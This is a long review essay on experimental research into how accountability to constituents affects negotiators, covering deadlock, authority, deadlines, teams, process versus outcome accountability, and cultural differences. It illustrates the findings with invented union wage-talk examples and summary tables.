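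Each participant played a delegate to a 35-nation conference on gases that damage the ozone layer. The conference had to decide how much power to give a commission that would set standards. Positions ran from 1 (a commission that could not enforce its standards) to 7 (a commission with strict policing), and every participant started at 1. Participants read descriptions of four stages of the talks rather than bargaining with one another. After each stage, they answered questions about how far they would move and what tactics they would use.

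The descriptions combined 16 variables. In the version meant to encourage compromise, the participant was an adviser who did not answer directly to constituents, the press paid little attention, relations were friendly and a deadline was close. In the version meant to discourage it, the participant was the chief representative, solely responsible for reaching an outcome acceptable to constituents. Press coverage was heavy, relations were hostile and there was no deadline.

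| Share who reached agreement | Encouraging version | Discouraging version |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 61% | 19% |
| Diplomats | 75% | 13% |

A third group of scientists read the discouraging version until the last stage, when they read the encouraging one, and 43% of them agreed. A late change in the situation could apparently undo much of the earlier stubbornness.

The difference in yielding between the two main versions had an effect size of r = .59, compared with an average of .31 for the single variables in the meta-analysis. Druckman took this as evidence that laboratory experiments may underestimate the pressures in real negotiations. But the two figures are not closely comparable, because these participants answered questions about what they would do, while most of the meta-analysis concerned people who were bargaining with someone.

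The .59 is also smaller than it looks for a package of 16 variables. The gap between two groups, relative to the variation within them, is only a little more than twice as wide at .59 as at .31. If the influences added up, two or three of average strength could have produced the .59. Either the pressures overlapped a great deal or most of them had little force on paper.

The simulation can't show how much of the difference came from accountability, because all the influences changed together. Druckman tried to separate them by asking participants to compare them in pairs and judge which made them more flexible. Both samples thought light press coverage had done the most to make them flexible in the later stages. They also thought that being an adviser had made them flexible, but they didn't consider being the chief representative important. These answers are weak evidence about causes, since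 people often don't know what influenced them, and no participant had been both an adviser and a chief representative.

### Later reviews

Later reviewers have covered many more experiments but have not replaced Druckman's estimate. *Negotiating as a Group Representative* is a narrative review of research on representatives. The largest later review is *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019), by Aleksovska and colleagues. They grouped its 266 experiments by accountability's effects on decisions, behavior and outcomes, and by features of the accountability, such as whom people answer to. They found many desirable effects on individual decisions and behavior, but negotiation is only a small part of their subject.

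They searched five databases for "accountability" and "experiment", added studies from earlier reviews and screened 6,559 records. Their selection is much easier to check than Druckman's, but it favors papers that use the word "accountability", a word many bargaining researchers did not use. Their list includes *Looking Tough*, Gruder's 1971 experiment and both of Klimoski's experiments, but not Benton's 1972 experiment or the two-edged sword paper. Even a modern statistical analysis of the studies on their list would therefore lack the best-known evidence that accountability can improve a deal.

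A new synthesis would be most useful for deadlock, since Druckman did not pool results on it. Bouwman, van Thiel and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Coalitions*, provide some evidence from a classroom experiment at a Dutch university. Students negotiated in groups of three over how to divide points. All three could share 80 points, or two could leave out the third and share 40, 60 or 70, depending on which two they were. In some sessions each negotiator had a randomly assigned viewer who acted as a judge.

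The accountable students were more likely to end without a deal, formed fewer agreements that included all three members, and earned fewer points as a group. But the judges were present during the talks, so the students were being watched as well as judged. The game also made any agreement unstable, because another deal would always give some of the players more. An even split among all three gives each about 27 points, while the first two players could get 30 each by dropping the third. Accountability may cause fewer deadlocks when the two sides can't easily replace each other, as with a union and a company.

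## Authority, deadlines and negotiating teams, 1987 to 2000

The early experiments gave stronger evidence that accountable negotiators settle slowly than that they fail to settle. In 1987, Roloff and Campion published an experiment in *Communication Monographs* that measured deadlock directly. Bargainers who answered to a group made more extreme opening offers, took longer and deadlocked more often than those who did not. They were also less satisfied with the outcome and thought the other side saw them as less cooperative.

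Roloff and Campion wanted to know what might reduce these effects, so they gave some bargainers authority to reach an agreement. Unlike Hermann and Kogan's comparison of delegates with leaders, their 1987 experiment varied authority and accountability separately.

### What authority changes

Accountable bargainers who had authority deadlocked significantly less often than those without it, though they still deadlocked more often than bargainers who answered to nobody. A union negotiator without authority has to guess whether the members will approve a 4% raise before she agrees to it, and refusing may seem safer than guessing wrong. With authority, she can sign without their approval, but she still has to justify the deal to them afterward.

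Roloff and Campion also recorded how far each bargainer's offers differed from what the group hoped to get. Accountable bargainers with authority made opening offers further from the group's position than those without it, but their final offers were closer. Since accountable bargainers tended to open with extreme offers, the ones with authority probably asked for more than the group wanted at first.

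Suppose the members hope for 5%. A negotiator with authority might open at 6% and come down to 4.8%. One without authority might open at 5%, as the members asked, so that every concession takes her below their target, and end at 4.3%. If this happened, constituents did better by giving their representative more freedom. But it would be strange for the bargainers without authority to give up more and still deadlock more often. Perhaps opponents expected them to open high and come down a long way, and thought their concessions too small.

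### Who feels the pressure

The 1987 experiment also measured self-monitoring, the tendency to watch how one comes across and adjust to the audience. Self-monitoring was usually related to people's offers only when they were accountable. High self-monitors opened closer to the group's position than low self-monitors but ended further from it.

Their opening offers fit the approval explanation well, since people who care about their audience should start by asking for what it wants. Their final offers fit less well, though by the end of the talks the person across the table may have become the audience they cared about most. These results are correlations with a trait the participants already had, so another difference between high and low self-monitors could explain them.

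*A reformulation of the intraorganizational bargaining process*, a Purdue University dissertation, found a similar difference between people in a simulated labor-management negotiation. Negotiators with low self-esteem were especially responsive to strong accountability pressure in how they preferred to bargain for their constituents. Those with high self-esteem responded about equally to strong and weak pressure. Training in how to bargain with one's own side also seemed to reduce the pressure. The dissertation concerned preferences, though, and a negotiator who prefers to hold out may still settle.

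### Why a deadline can backfire

Deadlines are a common remedy for slow talks. Mosterd and Rutte (2000), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, tested whether they work for representatives. They varied time pressure and whether people bargained for themselves or were accountable to constituents. Time pressure made people who bargained for themselves less competitive and more likely to reach agreement, but it made accountable representatives more competitive and more likely to end in deadlock. Mosterd and Rutte had predicted that the effect of time pressure would depend on accountability, which makes the result more convincing than a pattern noticed afterward.

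Their negotiation game had the payoffs of a game of chicken. In the usual story, two drivers race toward each other. The one who swerves looks weak, but if neither swerves, they crash. The wage talks would have this structure with the following invented payoffs, where the union's points come first:

| | Management gives way | Management holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Union gives way** | 60, 60 | 40, 80 |
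| **Union holds firm** | 80, 40 | 0, 0 |

Each side would like to hold firm while the other gives way, but giving way is better than deadlock if the other side holds firm. With these numbers, a union negotiator who cares only about the points should give way if she thinks the chance that management will hold firm is more than one in three.

If the members would blame her for giving way alone, and the blame would be as bad for her as losing 30 points, she should hold firm unless she is more than two thirds sure that management will also hold firm. If the blame would be as bad as losing 50 points, giving way alone would leave her with less than zero, and she should hold firm whatever management does. Her payoffs would then no longer be those of a game of chicken, although those of a manager who bargains for himself still would be.

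This helps explain why a deadline makes only some negotiators concede. Holding out carries little risk with an hour left, but with one minute left it may mean deadlock. That prospect frightens negotiators who would rather give way than fail to agree, but not representatives who prefer deadlock to being the one who gave in.

This explains why a deadline might fail to soften representatives, but not why they became more competitive. One possible explanation comes from *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003), which proposed that people under time pressure think less carefully and rely more on rules of thumb. If a representative's rule of thumb is that constituents want toughness, a deadline gives her less time to question it. A short negotiation also gives her less opportunity to show her constituents that she tried everything before settling, so she may try to prove it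 with threats.

A simpler explanation is that accountable negotiators concede slowly and run out of time. This could explain the extra deadlocks, but not the more competitive talks.

Mosterd and Rutte compared representatives with people who bargained for themselves, so the difference may be due to representing others as well as to accountability. Their result is still a good reason to distrust average effects of time pressure, including Druckman's.

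### How constituents react to deadlock

In the Dutch classroom experiment on coalitions, Bouwman and colleagues recorded no deadlocks in 54 negotiations without accountability and four in 60 with it. This is weak evidence that accountability leads to deadlock, because even if it made no difference, all four deadlocks would fall among the accountable groups about 7% of the time.

The experiment provides more evidence about how constituents respond. Each negotiator's viewer received a bonus worth 30% of the negotiator's points, and could deduct two points from the negotiator for a poor performance. Viewers deducted the points after 11% of the deals that included everyone, 17% of the deals between two players and 33% of the negotiations that ended without a deal.

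So these constituents punished deadlock more often than any other result, the opposite of what the traitor trap would lead a representative to expect. But the 33% comes from only about a dozen negotiators, and viewers who lose their own bonus when talks fail have an obvious reason to dislike deadlock. Union members who lose wages in a strike have a similar reason, but they may blame management for the strike.

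### Answering to the other side

The 1993 experiment by Kramer, Pommerenke and Newton varied how accountable negotiators were to each other and how strongly they identified with a group they shared. For instance, a union officer and a manager might both think of themselves mainly as people whose town depends on the factory. Negotiators who were more aware of a common identity preferred equal outcomes more strongly, especially when they were highly accountable to each other.

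Accountability therefore doesn't always push people toward winning. But in the wage talks, a preference for equality could lead negotiators to choose an even split over a better trade. Either deal gives one side as many points as the other, but the split looks more equal because each side gives up the same amount on each issue.

A later experiment shows that even people on one's own side don't always encourage competition. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015), 236 female students at the University of Southampton played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by competing whatever the other does, but both earn less if both compete than if both cooperate. Each student talked to her opponent by video for a minute before choosing whether to cooperate or compete.

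Some students played as individuals, while others belonged to groups of three that expected to share their earnings. Half of the students expected to discuss their choices afterward with the two people seated on their side of the laboratory, and the other half expected their choices to stay anonymous.

| Share who chose to compete | Individuals | Group members |
|---|---|---|
| Choice stayed anonymous | 17% | 26% |
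| Expected to discuss it with people on their side | 14% | 50% |

Expecting a discussion nearly doubled competition among group members but made no reliable difference among individuals. About half of the group members thought their own side wanted them to compete, whether choices were anonymous (50%) or not (55%). Accountability seems to have made people act on what they thought the group wanted more than it changed those beliefs. The students gave these answers after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choices.

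The results for the anonymous groups also help to decide between Blake's two explanations, loyalty and fear. When nobody could find out what they had chosen, group members did not compete significantly more than individuals did, even though their teammates would share the winnings. This favors fear over loyalty. But the teammates were strangers in nearby cubicles, and a union officer who has worked beside the members for 20 years may be loyal to them even when they can't find out what the officer did.

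### Teams under pressure from constituents

Most experiments on representatives had them bargain alone, although unions and companies often send several people. O'Connor's (1994) doctoral dissertation, *Negotiation teams*, compared solo negotiators with teams that could confer in private and teams that could not. In each arrangement, accountability to constituents was high for some negotiators and low for others. Teams differed from solo negotiators, whether or not they could confer in private.

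In her 1997 article *Groups and solos in context*, O'Connor reported that accountable teams, unlike accountable solo negotiators, did not become contentious. Each member of a team felt little responsibility for the outcome, and O'Connor concluded that the pressure had spread across the members. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. O'Connor cited a 1968 study of emergencies in which people were less likely to help a stranger if they thought others had also heard the call for help.

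The invented payoffs for the game of chicken show how spreading the blame could matter. A union negotiator who would lose 30 points of standing by giving way holds firm unless she is more than 67% sure that management will hold firm too. If a team of three shared that blame equally, each negotiator would lose only 10 points, and giving way would become the better choice once they were more than 40% sure. The union's members may also be unable to tell who on the team suggested the concession, in which case no negotiator has to fear even a third of the blame.

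Accountable solos thought they were at a disadvantage before the negotiation began, and O'Connor suggested that this might be why they competed. The dissertation adds a surprising detail. Under high accountability, solos opened with lower demands than teams did. Accountable solos may therefore have been tough for defensive reasons, like a union negotiator who asks for only 5% because she expects to do badly and then threatens a strike to keep it. (This doesn't contradict Roloff and Campion's finding about extreme opening offers, because they compared accountable bargainers with unaccountable ones, not with teams.)

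According to the dissertation, teams got their best outcomes on the issues that allowed trades when accountability was low. This is hard to explain by diffusion of responsibility, because if accountable teams hardly felt the pressure, they should have done about as well. Constituents may have made teams more cautious about trades without making them more aggressive, or members may have spent some of their time working out how to explain the deal.

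(Bouwman and colleagues at one point cite the 1997 article as showing that accountable teams behave more competitively, but it found this for solos.)

### Is it really the shared responsibility?

Teams may also learn more than solo negotiators, which could make accountability less harmful. *Team negotiation*, a 1996 paper by Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, found that when at least one side was a team, negotiators exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and earned a higher joint profit. A team that realizes management cares more about scheduling than pay, for example, has less reason to make threats.

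O'Connor's teams also judged the other side's priorities more accurately than solo negotiators did on the issues that allowed trades. But this did not lead them to more integrative agreements overall, so better information only partly explains her results.

Confidence is harder to rule out as an explanation. Teams left the talks thinking they had been more powerful than the other side, while accountable solos had felt disadvantaged from the start. A person who feels weak may fight because she expects the other side to exploit her, whether or not she feels responsible for the result. *Team negotiation* found that both teams and solos believed teams had an advantage over solo opponents, although the outcomes did not support this belief. An experimenter could test this explanation by telling some accountable solos that they were in a strong position. If they stopped being contentious while still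 feeling fully responsible, confidence would be the better explanation.

Another possibility is that teammates already put so much pressure on one another that constituents add little. *Toward a Culture-by-Context Perspective on Negotiation* (Gelfand, Brett and colleagues, 2013), which also found that teams had different effects in Taiwan and the United States, describes team members as watching one another's behavior. It also cites evidence that teams set higher goals than solos and compete more. O'Connor's teams made first offers that favored themselves more than solos' did. Pressure from teammates could explain why accountability did not make these teams more contentious. This explanation fits less well with her finding that the members felt little responsibility.

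The theory of shared responsibility also has to explain why the same protection doesn't encourage aggression. Doyle, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Team Structures Limit Joint Gain in Interteam Negotiations*, argue that people can hide behind a team and behave more aggressively than they would alone. Both effects are plausible. A negotiator with a team to hide behind may make more threats if she usually avoids them for fear of looking rude, or more concessions if she usually avoids them for fear of looking disloyal.

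Doyle and colleagues ran four studies of teams negotiating with teams and found that teams with an appointed leader reached lower joint gains than teams of equals. O'Connor's account would predict this result if responsibility falls mainly on the leader. Doyle and colleagues instead argue that members of a team with a leader discuss and combine less of what they know, which strengthens the fixed-pie perception and leads to competitive tactics. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could appoint a leader who alone had to justify the deal but had no more say than anyone else during the talks.

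Peterson and Thompson (1997), in *Negotiation teamwork*, compared teams of friends with teams of strangers, some of them accountable to a supervisor. Strangers felt most cohesive when they were accountable, while friends felt least cohesive. Among strangers, more cohesive teams also performed better. Accountability may give strangers a common purpose but make friends worry about who will take the blame.

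### When a team deadlocks for good reason

*Avoiding the Agreement Trap* reports two experiments on a real-estate sale in which the two sides' interests were so far apart that both would do better to walk away. Teams of two or three were more likely to walk away than people negotiating alone. In the second experiment, a teammate helped most on the side with the greater need to judge whether the buyer's and seller's interests were compatible.

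A higher rate of deadlock is therefore bad only if there was a deal worth making. If the company can afford no more than 2% and the members can all get 5% elsewhere, their representative should refuse to settle. Studies of accountability and deadlock usually give both sides a reason to agree, so we can learn little from them about whether accountable negotiators are better at recognizing a bad deal.

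*When are Teams an Asset in Negotiations*, a 2011 review by Cohen and Thompson, concludes that teams do better than solo negotiators when there are several issues and the two sides have information to share. But teams are more self-interested and less trusted, so they can do worse when interests are opposed. A union might therefore gain more from sending a team to discuss pay and shifts together than to argue only about pay.

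### How much freedom to give a representative

Constituents who want fewer deadlocks could give their representative authority to sign. The 1987 experiment suggests that this helps even when she has to answer to them later. It also suggests that she won't necessarily concede more, since accountable bargainers with authority ended closer to the group's position. But this is only one experiment, and full authority has a disadvantage in distributive bargaining. A union negotiator who cannot sign without a vote can truthfully tell management that the members would reject a 4% offer. If she can sign it herself, management has more reason to keep pressing her.

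Constituents should be more cautious about deadlines. A negotiator who does not know that they would prefer a modest deal to none may spend the last half hour before the deadline proving that she did not give in.

The kind of limit members set also matters, as the table of points for the wage talks shows. Suppose the members want at least 60 points. They could tell their negotiator to accept no less than 4% and no less than six days' notice, which leaves her nine packages. All nine are worth at least 60 points to the union, but they exclude the trade that gives each side 80, because it provides less than six days' notice. If the members instead let her sign any package worth at least 60 points in total, she has 14 options, including that trade. Few unions have a table of points, but members can still tell their negotiator before Thursday that they would accept two days' notice in return for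 6%.

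## Accountability for the process and for the result since 1985

When members tell their negotiator what they would accept, she also learns what they want to hear when she reports back. By 1985, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that accountable people think differently depending on whether they know their audience's views. That year, he complained that laboratory studies of judgment took place in a "social vacuum."

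*Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation on accountability, describes an experiment in which participants took positions on controversial social issues. Those who knew what their audience thought moved toward its view, while those who didn't know considered more sides of an issue and how those sides were related, judging by the thoughts they had recorded in private.

*Accountable for What?*, a 2021 study of civil servants, explains that people who know what their audience expects can reach a defensible position with little effort by adopting the view their audience expects. People who don't know have to anticipate objections from several directions, so they criticize their own reasoning first. People who learn that they must justify a decision only after making it mostly look for arguments in its favor.

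Tetlock found that accountability made people less likely to rely too heavily on the evidence they read first, but only if they knew before reading that they would have to justify their conclusions.

His finding about unknown audiences seems to conflict with Benton and Druckman's 1974 experiment, in which representatives who had heard nothing from their constituents bargained much like those under orders to win. If not knowing the audience's view makes people think carefully, those representatives should have been more thoughtful. But they may have believed they did know it, because a representative has a ready-made idea of what constituents want, whereas a stranger's opinion on a social issue is hard to guess. Constituents who don't state their views might make a representative more careful only if she has no stereotype of them to rely on.

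### Judging how she negotiated

In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described accountability as a matter of "who must answer to whom for what under what ground rules." The members' views concern the "whom." From the early 1990s, researchers also varied the "what." Under outcome accountability, people answer only for the result, and under process accountability they answer for how they reached it. On Sunday the members could ask their negotiator how much she won, or how she found out what management cared about and why she made the offers she did.

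Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways to stop people from putting more money into a failing project. The three most effective were making bad outcomes less threatening, setting a minimum target in advance, and judging decision makers on their process rather than the outcome. People who answer for results have a reason to keep spending until their first decision looks right. Judging them on their process lets them admit that a sensible decision turned out badly.

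In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people held accountable for how they made their judgments estimated probabilities more accurately than people held accountable for the outcomes. By then, process accountability seemed like an easy way to improve poor judgment.

The 1992 result has not held up well. In 2021, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated the experiment, following the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, and did not find the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the replication attempt as failed. Escalation of commitment, the tendency that Simonson and Staw wanted to reduce, is also less certain than it once seemed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found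 only partial support for a classic 1976 experiment on it.

### The fixed pie in two experiments

The best-known application to bargaining concerns the fixed-pie perception. Negotiators often don't know the other side's priorities, and they then tend to assume that the other side wants the same things and values them in the same way (Pietroni et al., 2008). A union negotiator who cares twice as much about pay as about notice of shift changes would assume that management does too, and so see nothing to trade.

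De Dreu, Koole and Steinel (2000), in *Unfixing the fixed-pie*, predicted that negotiators would give up the fixed-pie belief if they had a motive to be accurate. To create that motive, they held some negotiators accountable for how they negotiated and left the others unaccountable. In their first experiment, which used face-to-face negotiations, the accountable negotiators had weaker fixed-pie perceptions and reached more integrative agreements.

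That result could mean that accountable negotiators asked more questions and so learned more, or that they made better use of what they heard. The second experiment held the exchange of information constant, and accountable negotiators still revised their fixed-pie perceptions. They must therefore have interpreted the same information differently, although they may also ask more questions when they are free to do so.

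The second experiment also showed that accountability had its effect while negotiators were taking in information about outcomes, which fits Tetlock's finding about timing. If a union negotiator learns on Friday that the members will ask about her method, it is too late for her to listen more carefully to what management told her on Thursday.

### From an expected question to a trade

Psychologists explain these results by epistemic motivation, the wish to understand a situation accurately. A negotiator who expects questions about her method wants to be able to answer them. If someone might ask why she thought management cared most about pay, she has to notice that she only assumed it. When management's negotiator accepts a point about pay quickly and then argues for an hour about shifts, she is more likely to see that management cares more about shifts. She can then offer two days' notice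 in return for 6%, which gives each side 80 points.

But she could also use the same knowledge against management. Because she knows it badly wants to reschedule workers at short notice, she might refuse to shorten the notice period until it accepts 6%, and then shorten it only to six days. The union would get 100 points and management 40, so their combined total would be 20 points lower than in the trade. If management refused, both sides could end up with nothing.

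De Dreu, Beersma and colleagues (2006) therefore argued in *Motivated Information Processing, Strategic Choice, and the Quality of Negotiated Agreement* that good agreements depend on epistemic motivation, on whether negotiators care about the other side, and on how the two combine. They again used process accountability to raise epistemic motivation. In one experiment, negotiators who were both process-accountable and cooperative remembered more cooperative than competitive tactics. In further work, such negotiators trusted each other more and reached better agreements.

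It is uncertain whether process accountability needs cooperative motives or only works better with them. In *Outcome and process accountability in negotiation* (2011), Simões reads the earlier research as showing that process accountability improves accuracy and joint outcomes whatever people's motives, and that cooperation adds a moderate further benefit. This view is more optimistic than the 2006 argument. The two views predict different results for a selfish negotiator who expects questions about her method, but the 2011 experiment could not test this because Simões encouraged all the participants to cooperate.

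### Professional negotiators under two kinds of review

Simões recruited employees of Portuguese service and industrial firms who regularly negotiated as part of their jobs. He dropped three pairs who seemed much less cooperative than the rest, which left 44 pairs. One member of each pair played a successful job candidate and the other represented the employer. They had up to 20 minutes to settle five issues, some of which allowed trades. Simões told all the pairs to collaborate and to expect to work together the next day.

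Simões varied process and outcome accountability separately. Some participants expected a group of experts to examine their procedures, decisions and strategies, some expected the experts to examine the quality of the agreement, some expected both, and some expected neither. The accountable participants also expected an interview with a negotiation expert the next day, a procedure he took from the 2000 experiments. They received a sheet for notes, with a space for their outcomes, their way of negotiating, or both.

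| What the experts would examine | Average joint outcome, in points |
|---|---|
| Neither | 916 |
| The agreement only | 968 |
| The way of negotiating only | 1,150 |
| Both | 1,326 |

Answering for the process made a large difference. Answering only for the agreement did not produce reliably better outcomes than answering for nothing.

After the talks, participants estimated how many points each option had been worth to the other side. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is completely accurate, those who were accountable for their process averaged .64 and the others .39. Outcome accountability had no such effect. When Simões controlled for accuracy, the link between process accountability and joint outcomes shrank from .62 to .14 and was no longer statistically significant. We would expect this if process accountability leads to trades by helping people understand the other side's priorities.

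It doesn't prove that sequence, because participants made their estimates after agreeing. A pair that found a good trade by chance would learn something about each other's priorities from the fact that both were happy with it. The note sheet is also a complication, because people with a space headed "my way of negotiating" may have written down what the other side seemed to want, and the notes could have helped them even if they didn't care about the experts' opinion.

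Simões concluded that outcome accountability raises joint outcomes only in combination with process accountability. Pairs who answered for both did clearly better than pairs who answered for the process alone, which is good evidence for part of this claim. But the claim also requires outcome accountability to help more when negotiators answer for the process than when they don't, and the paper's figures on this are inconsistent. It reports a significant interaction, with an F of 5.37. If the 44 pairs were evenly divided among the four conditions, the printed averages and standard deviations give an F of only about 2.8, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about one time in ten.

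### Larger gains or equal shares

Simões also divided the higher score in each pair by the lower to measure how evenly the pair split its gains. The ratio averaged 1.04 for pairs who were accountable for the agreement and 1.26 for pairs who were not. If a pair had 1,000 points to share, a ratio of 1.04 would mean about 510 for one negotiator and 490 for the other, while 1.26 would mean about 558 and 442.

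The safest reading of Simões's results is that outcome accountability made shares more equal and process accountability made the total larger. The paper's summary says that process-accountable negotiators gained more, while the rest tended to divide their gains more equally. That contrast is only partly justified, because process accountability had no significant effect on how people divided the points. Simões also writes at one point that unaccountable pairs were the more egalitarian, which is hard to reconcile with the averages.

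The approval reading would predict equal shares here. Simões suspected that participants took the instruction to collaborate as a hint that the experts would like an equal division. Those who expected the experts to look at the agreement then divided equally, and may have stopped looking for a better agreement.

The low joint outcome for pairs who were accountable only for the agreement is surprising because in the 1984 two-edged sword experiment, accountability improved the deal for negotiators who expected to cooperate. Simões pointed to a difference in who judged the negotiators. In the 1984 experiment, participants represented a company, and their points were converted into real money. Highly accountable participants were told that the company's owner alone would judge how effective they had been, write an assessment and divide the money accordingly. The Portuguese negotiators were judged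 by unknown experts with no say over their pay, which may have given them much less reason to hold out for high scores.

### Forecasters who answered for accuracy

Process accountability did worse than outcome accountability in the largest test of the two, which involved forecasting rather than negotiation. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament. Participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could keep updating their answers.

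Everyone in the main comparison received the same training. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, for their process, or equally for both. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a forecast and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to something that then happens scores .25² + .25², or .125. The averages below pool the forecasts in each condition.

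| What forecasters answered for | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | .28 |
| Both | .30 |
| Process | .33 |

Answering for accuracy had a modest but statistically reliable advantage, which grew over time. Another group, which was not accountable for anything, scored worst at .41, but it is a poor comparison because Chang and colleagues recruited its members separately and gave them no training. Process accountability had a different benefit, because people who had to show good reasoning wrote explanations that helped other forecasters improve.

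Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a batter, which adds pressure without telling him how to swing. But a batter who faces 137 pitches can learn from his misses. Forecasters who were accountable for accuracy received a score whenever a question was settled, about three times a month, and could try another approach on the next one. Those who were accountable for process received monthly scores for their reasoning. They learned how events had turned out but did not see a breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. Feedback may therefore explain some of the difference between the groups.

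A negotiator in a 20-minute experiment gets no such practice, and a union officer who bargains over wages once a year gets very little. The officer also has a more dependable method than a forecaster does. Finding out which issue matters more to management usually improves a deal, while even excellent research may not reveal what North Korea will do. Outcome accountability should therefore look better for people who make many similar judgments under uncertainty, and process accountability for people who bargain rarely over several issues.

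Research on learning from several clues also suggests that the task matters. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, challenged the view that process accountability is always better. According to Sluga, process accountability helped people in tasks where they had to work out how much each clue counted. Estimating what each issue is worth to management is such a task, at least when a package's value is the sum of its parts, as in the wage talks.

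### Care that is only for show

A process review can also reward people for seeming careful. In the forecasting tournament, half of the process score came from counts of activity, including how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they put in their explanations and how many news stories they opened. Those habits had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, but someone could open a dozen stories without reading them. Anyone trying to raise their score this way would have had to do some guessing, because Chang and colleagues told forecasters only in general terms how they were scored. Trained forecasters determined the other half of the score by rating the explanations, partly on how useful they were.

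Following the accepted method is also safe because, as Chang and colleagues point out, people can defend a bad result by saying that they did everything best practice required. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish the error of sticking too closely to the rules from that of straying too far from them. Sluga reports that people who answered for outcomes performed better when the prescribed method didn't suit the task. Suppose the union's handbook tells its negotiators to settle pay before they discuss anything else. A negotiator who follows it will pass the review but lose the chance to trade notice for pay.

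The reviewer usually has to rely on the negotiator's own account, too. An expert who interviews her the next day hears a story about the talks, which she can improve overnight. (A complete record would make this harder, and an AI negotiator could supply one.)

*Accountable for What?* tested the predictions that civil servants held accountable for following specific rules would put less effort into their decisions, and be more impartial, than those held accountable for meeting general standards. Its two experiments gave tentative support to the first prediction and none to the second.

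### Why it helps, when it helps

Sluga lists several explanations for the benefits of process accountability. One is that people who answer for results feel more stress because they have less control over results than over process, but the only study he knew of that measured stress found similar levels under both kinds of accountability. Another is that experimenters may have announced process reviews in a friendlier tone, so that participants felt trusted. The explanation with the most support is that process accountability makes people consider more information or think about it more deliberately, although Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference in how much information people gathered.

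Recent tests outside negotiation have often found no benefit. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) reports two experiments in which neither process nor outcome accountability reduced loss aversion, the tendency to avoid losses even when that is irrational. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on politically charged tasks or tasks in which chance played a large part, and sometimes made it worse. Sluga noted a few years later that almost no one had independently replicated research comparing the two kinds of accountability.

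None of these disappointing results came from studies of negotiation, where the evidence is more consistent. But much of that evidence comes from De Dreu and his colleagues, and Simões borrowed part of their procedure. A large replication by researchers with no stake in the theory would be more informative than another small experiment in the same style.

### When the members do the reviewing

The Portuguese negotiators expected experts to examine their method, and experts are likely to approve of a negotiator who asks about the other side's priorities. Constituents may prefer threats to questions, so a negotiator who expects them to judge her method that way may make more threats, as the representatives in *Looking Tough* did when their constituents watched them.

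Process accountability to constituents could therefore work quite differently from process accountability to experts. Tetlock's finding about known audiences suggests that its effect would depend on what the representative thinks her constituents consider good negotiating. The members could influence her view by telling her before Thursday that on Sunday they will ask which issue mattered most to management, how she found out, and what she tried to get in return for each concession. She would have trouble answering those questions if she had spent the talks making threats.

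## Culture and the response to accountability, 1999 to 2013

A representative who doesn't know what her constituents consider good negotiating may assume they approve of what people around her usually approve of. American students seem to have assumed this was toughness. But Gelfand and Realo pointed out that researchers had tested accountability mainly in the United States, on mostly white, middle-class participants, and that Western samples represent only about 27% of humankind.

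The project grew out of the older research. Gelfand had studied the question in her 1996 dissertation, *Attributes of individualism/collectivism and the behavior of representatives in intergroup negotiations*. Peter Carnevale, who had worked on *Looking Tough*, chaired her committee.

Gelfand and Realo argued that accountability enforces norms, because people who expect to be judged do what they think is socially acceptable. In individualist cultures, people see themselves as separate from their groups, and norms favor assertiveness and confrontation. People in collectivist cultures see themselves as part of their groups, and their norms favor harmony, especially within the group. Accountability should therefore make individualists more competitive and collectivists more cooperative.

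Having to face their members should make union negotiators tougher if they grew up among people who admire holding out for a 6% raise, and more conciliatory if they grew up among people who find an open quarrel with management embarrassing.

### Bargaining over an advertisement

People in the same country also differ in how collectivist they are, so Gelfand and Realo measured each participant's collectivism. Participants rated 16 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The statements included "I hate to disagree with others in my group" and others about putting family or group before oneself.

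The first study was a bargaining experiment with 102 students at a Midwestern university, 66 of them Caucasian and 36 Asian American. Each student spent ten minutes getting to know a partner of the same gender and ethnic background. The partners then separated, and each learned that he or she would represent the other, called the manager, in talks with another representative, also of the same gender and ethnic background.

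One negotiator was buying an advertisement from the other. They had 15 minutes to settle the discount, the number of colors, the payment deadline and the number of people who would receive the advertisement. The first two issues were distributive, but they could trade on the other two because the seller cared more about prompt payment and the buyer more about circulation. Splitting all four issues evenly gave each side 4,800 points. Splitting only the first two and making the best trade on the others gave each side 6,200. The points earned them lottery tickets for cash prizes.

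As in Benton's 1972 experiment, every negotiator represented someone. In the 23 highly accountable pairs, representatives expected to write a one-page justification of the deal. The manager would read it, evaluate the representative and decide how many of the tickets the representative would get. In the other 28 pairs, the manager would never see the deal, and the two partners would divide the tickets equally.

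Collectivism went with opposite behavior in the two conditions:

| | More collectivist pairs, compared with less collectivist ones |
|---|---|
| **High accountability** | More willing to concede beforehand, reported more cooperation, earned more points |
| **Low accountability** | Less willing to concede beforehand, reported less cooperation, earned fewer points |

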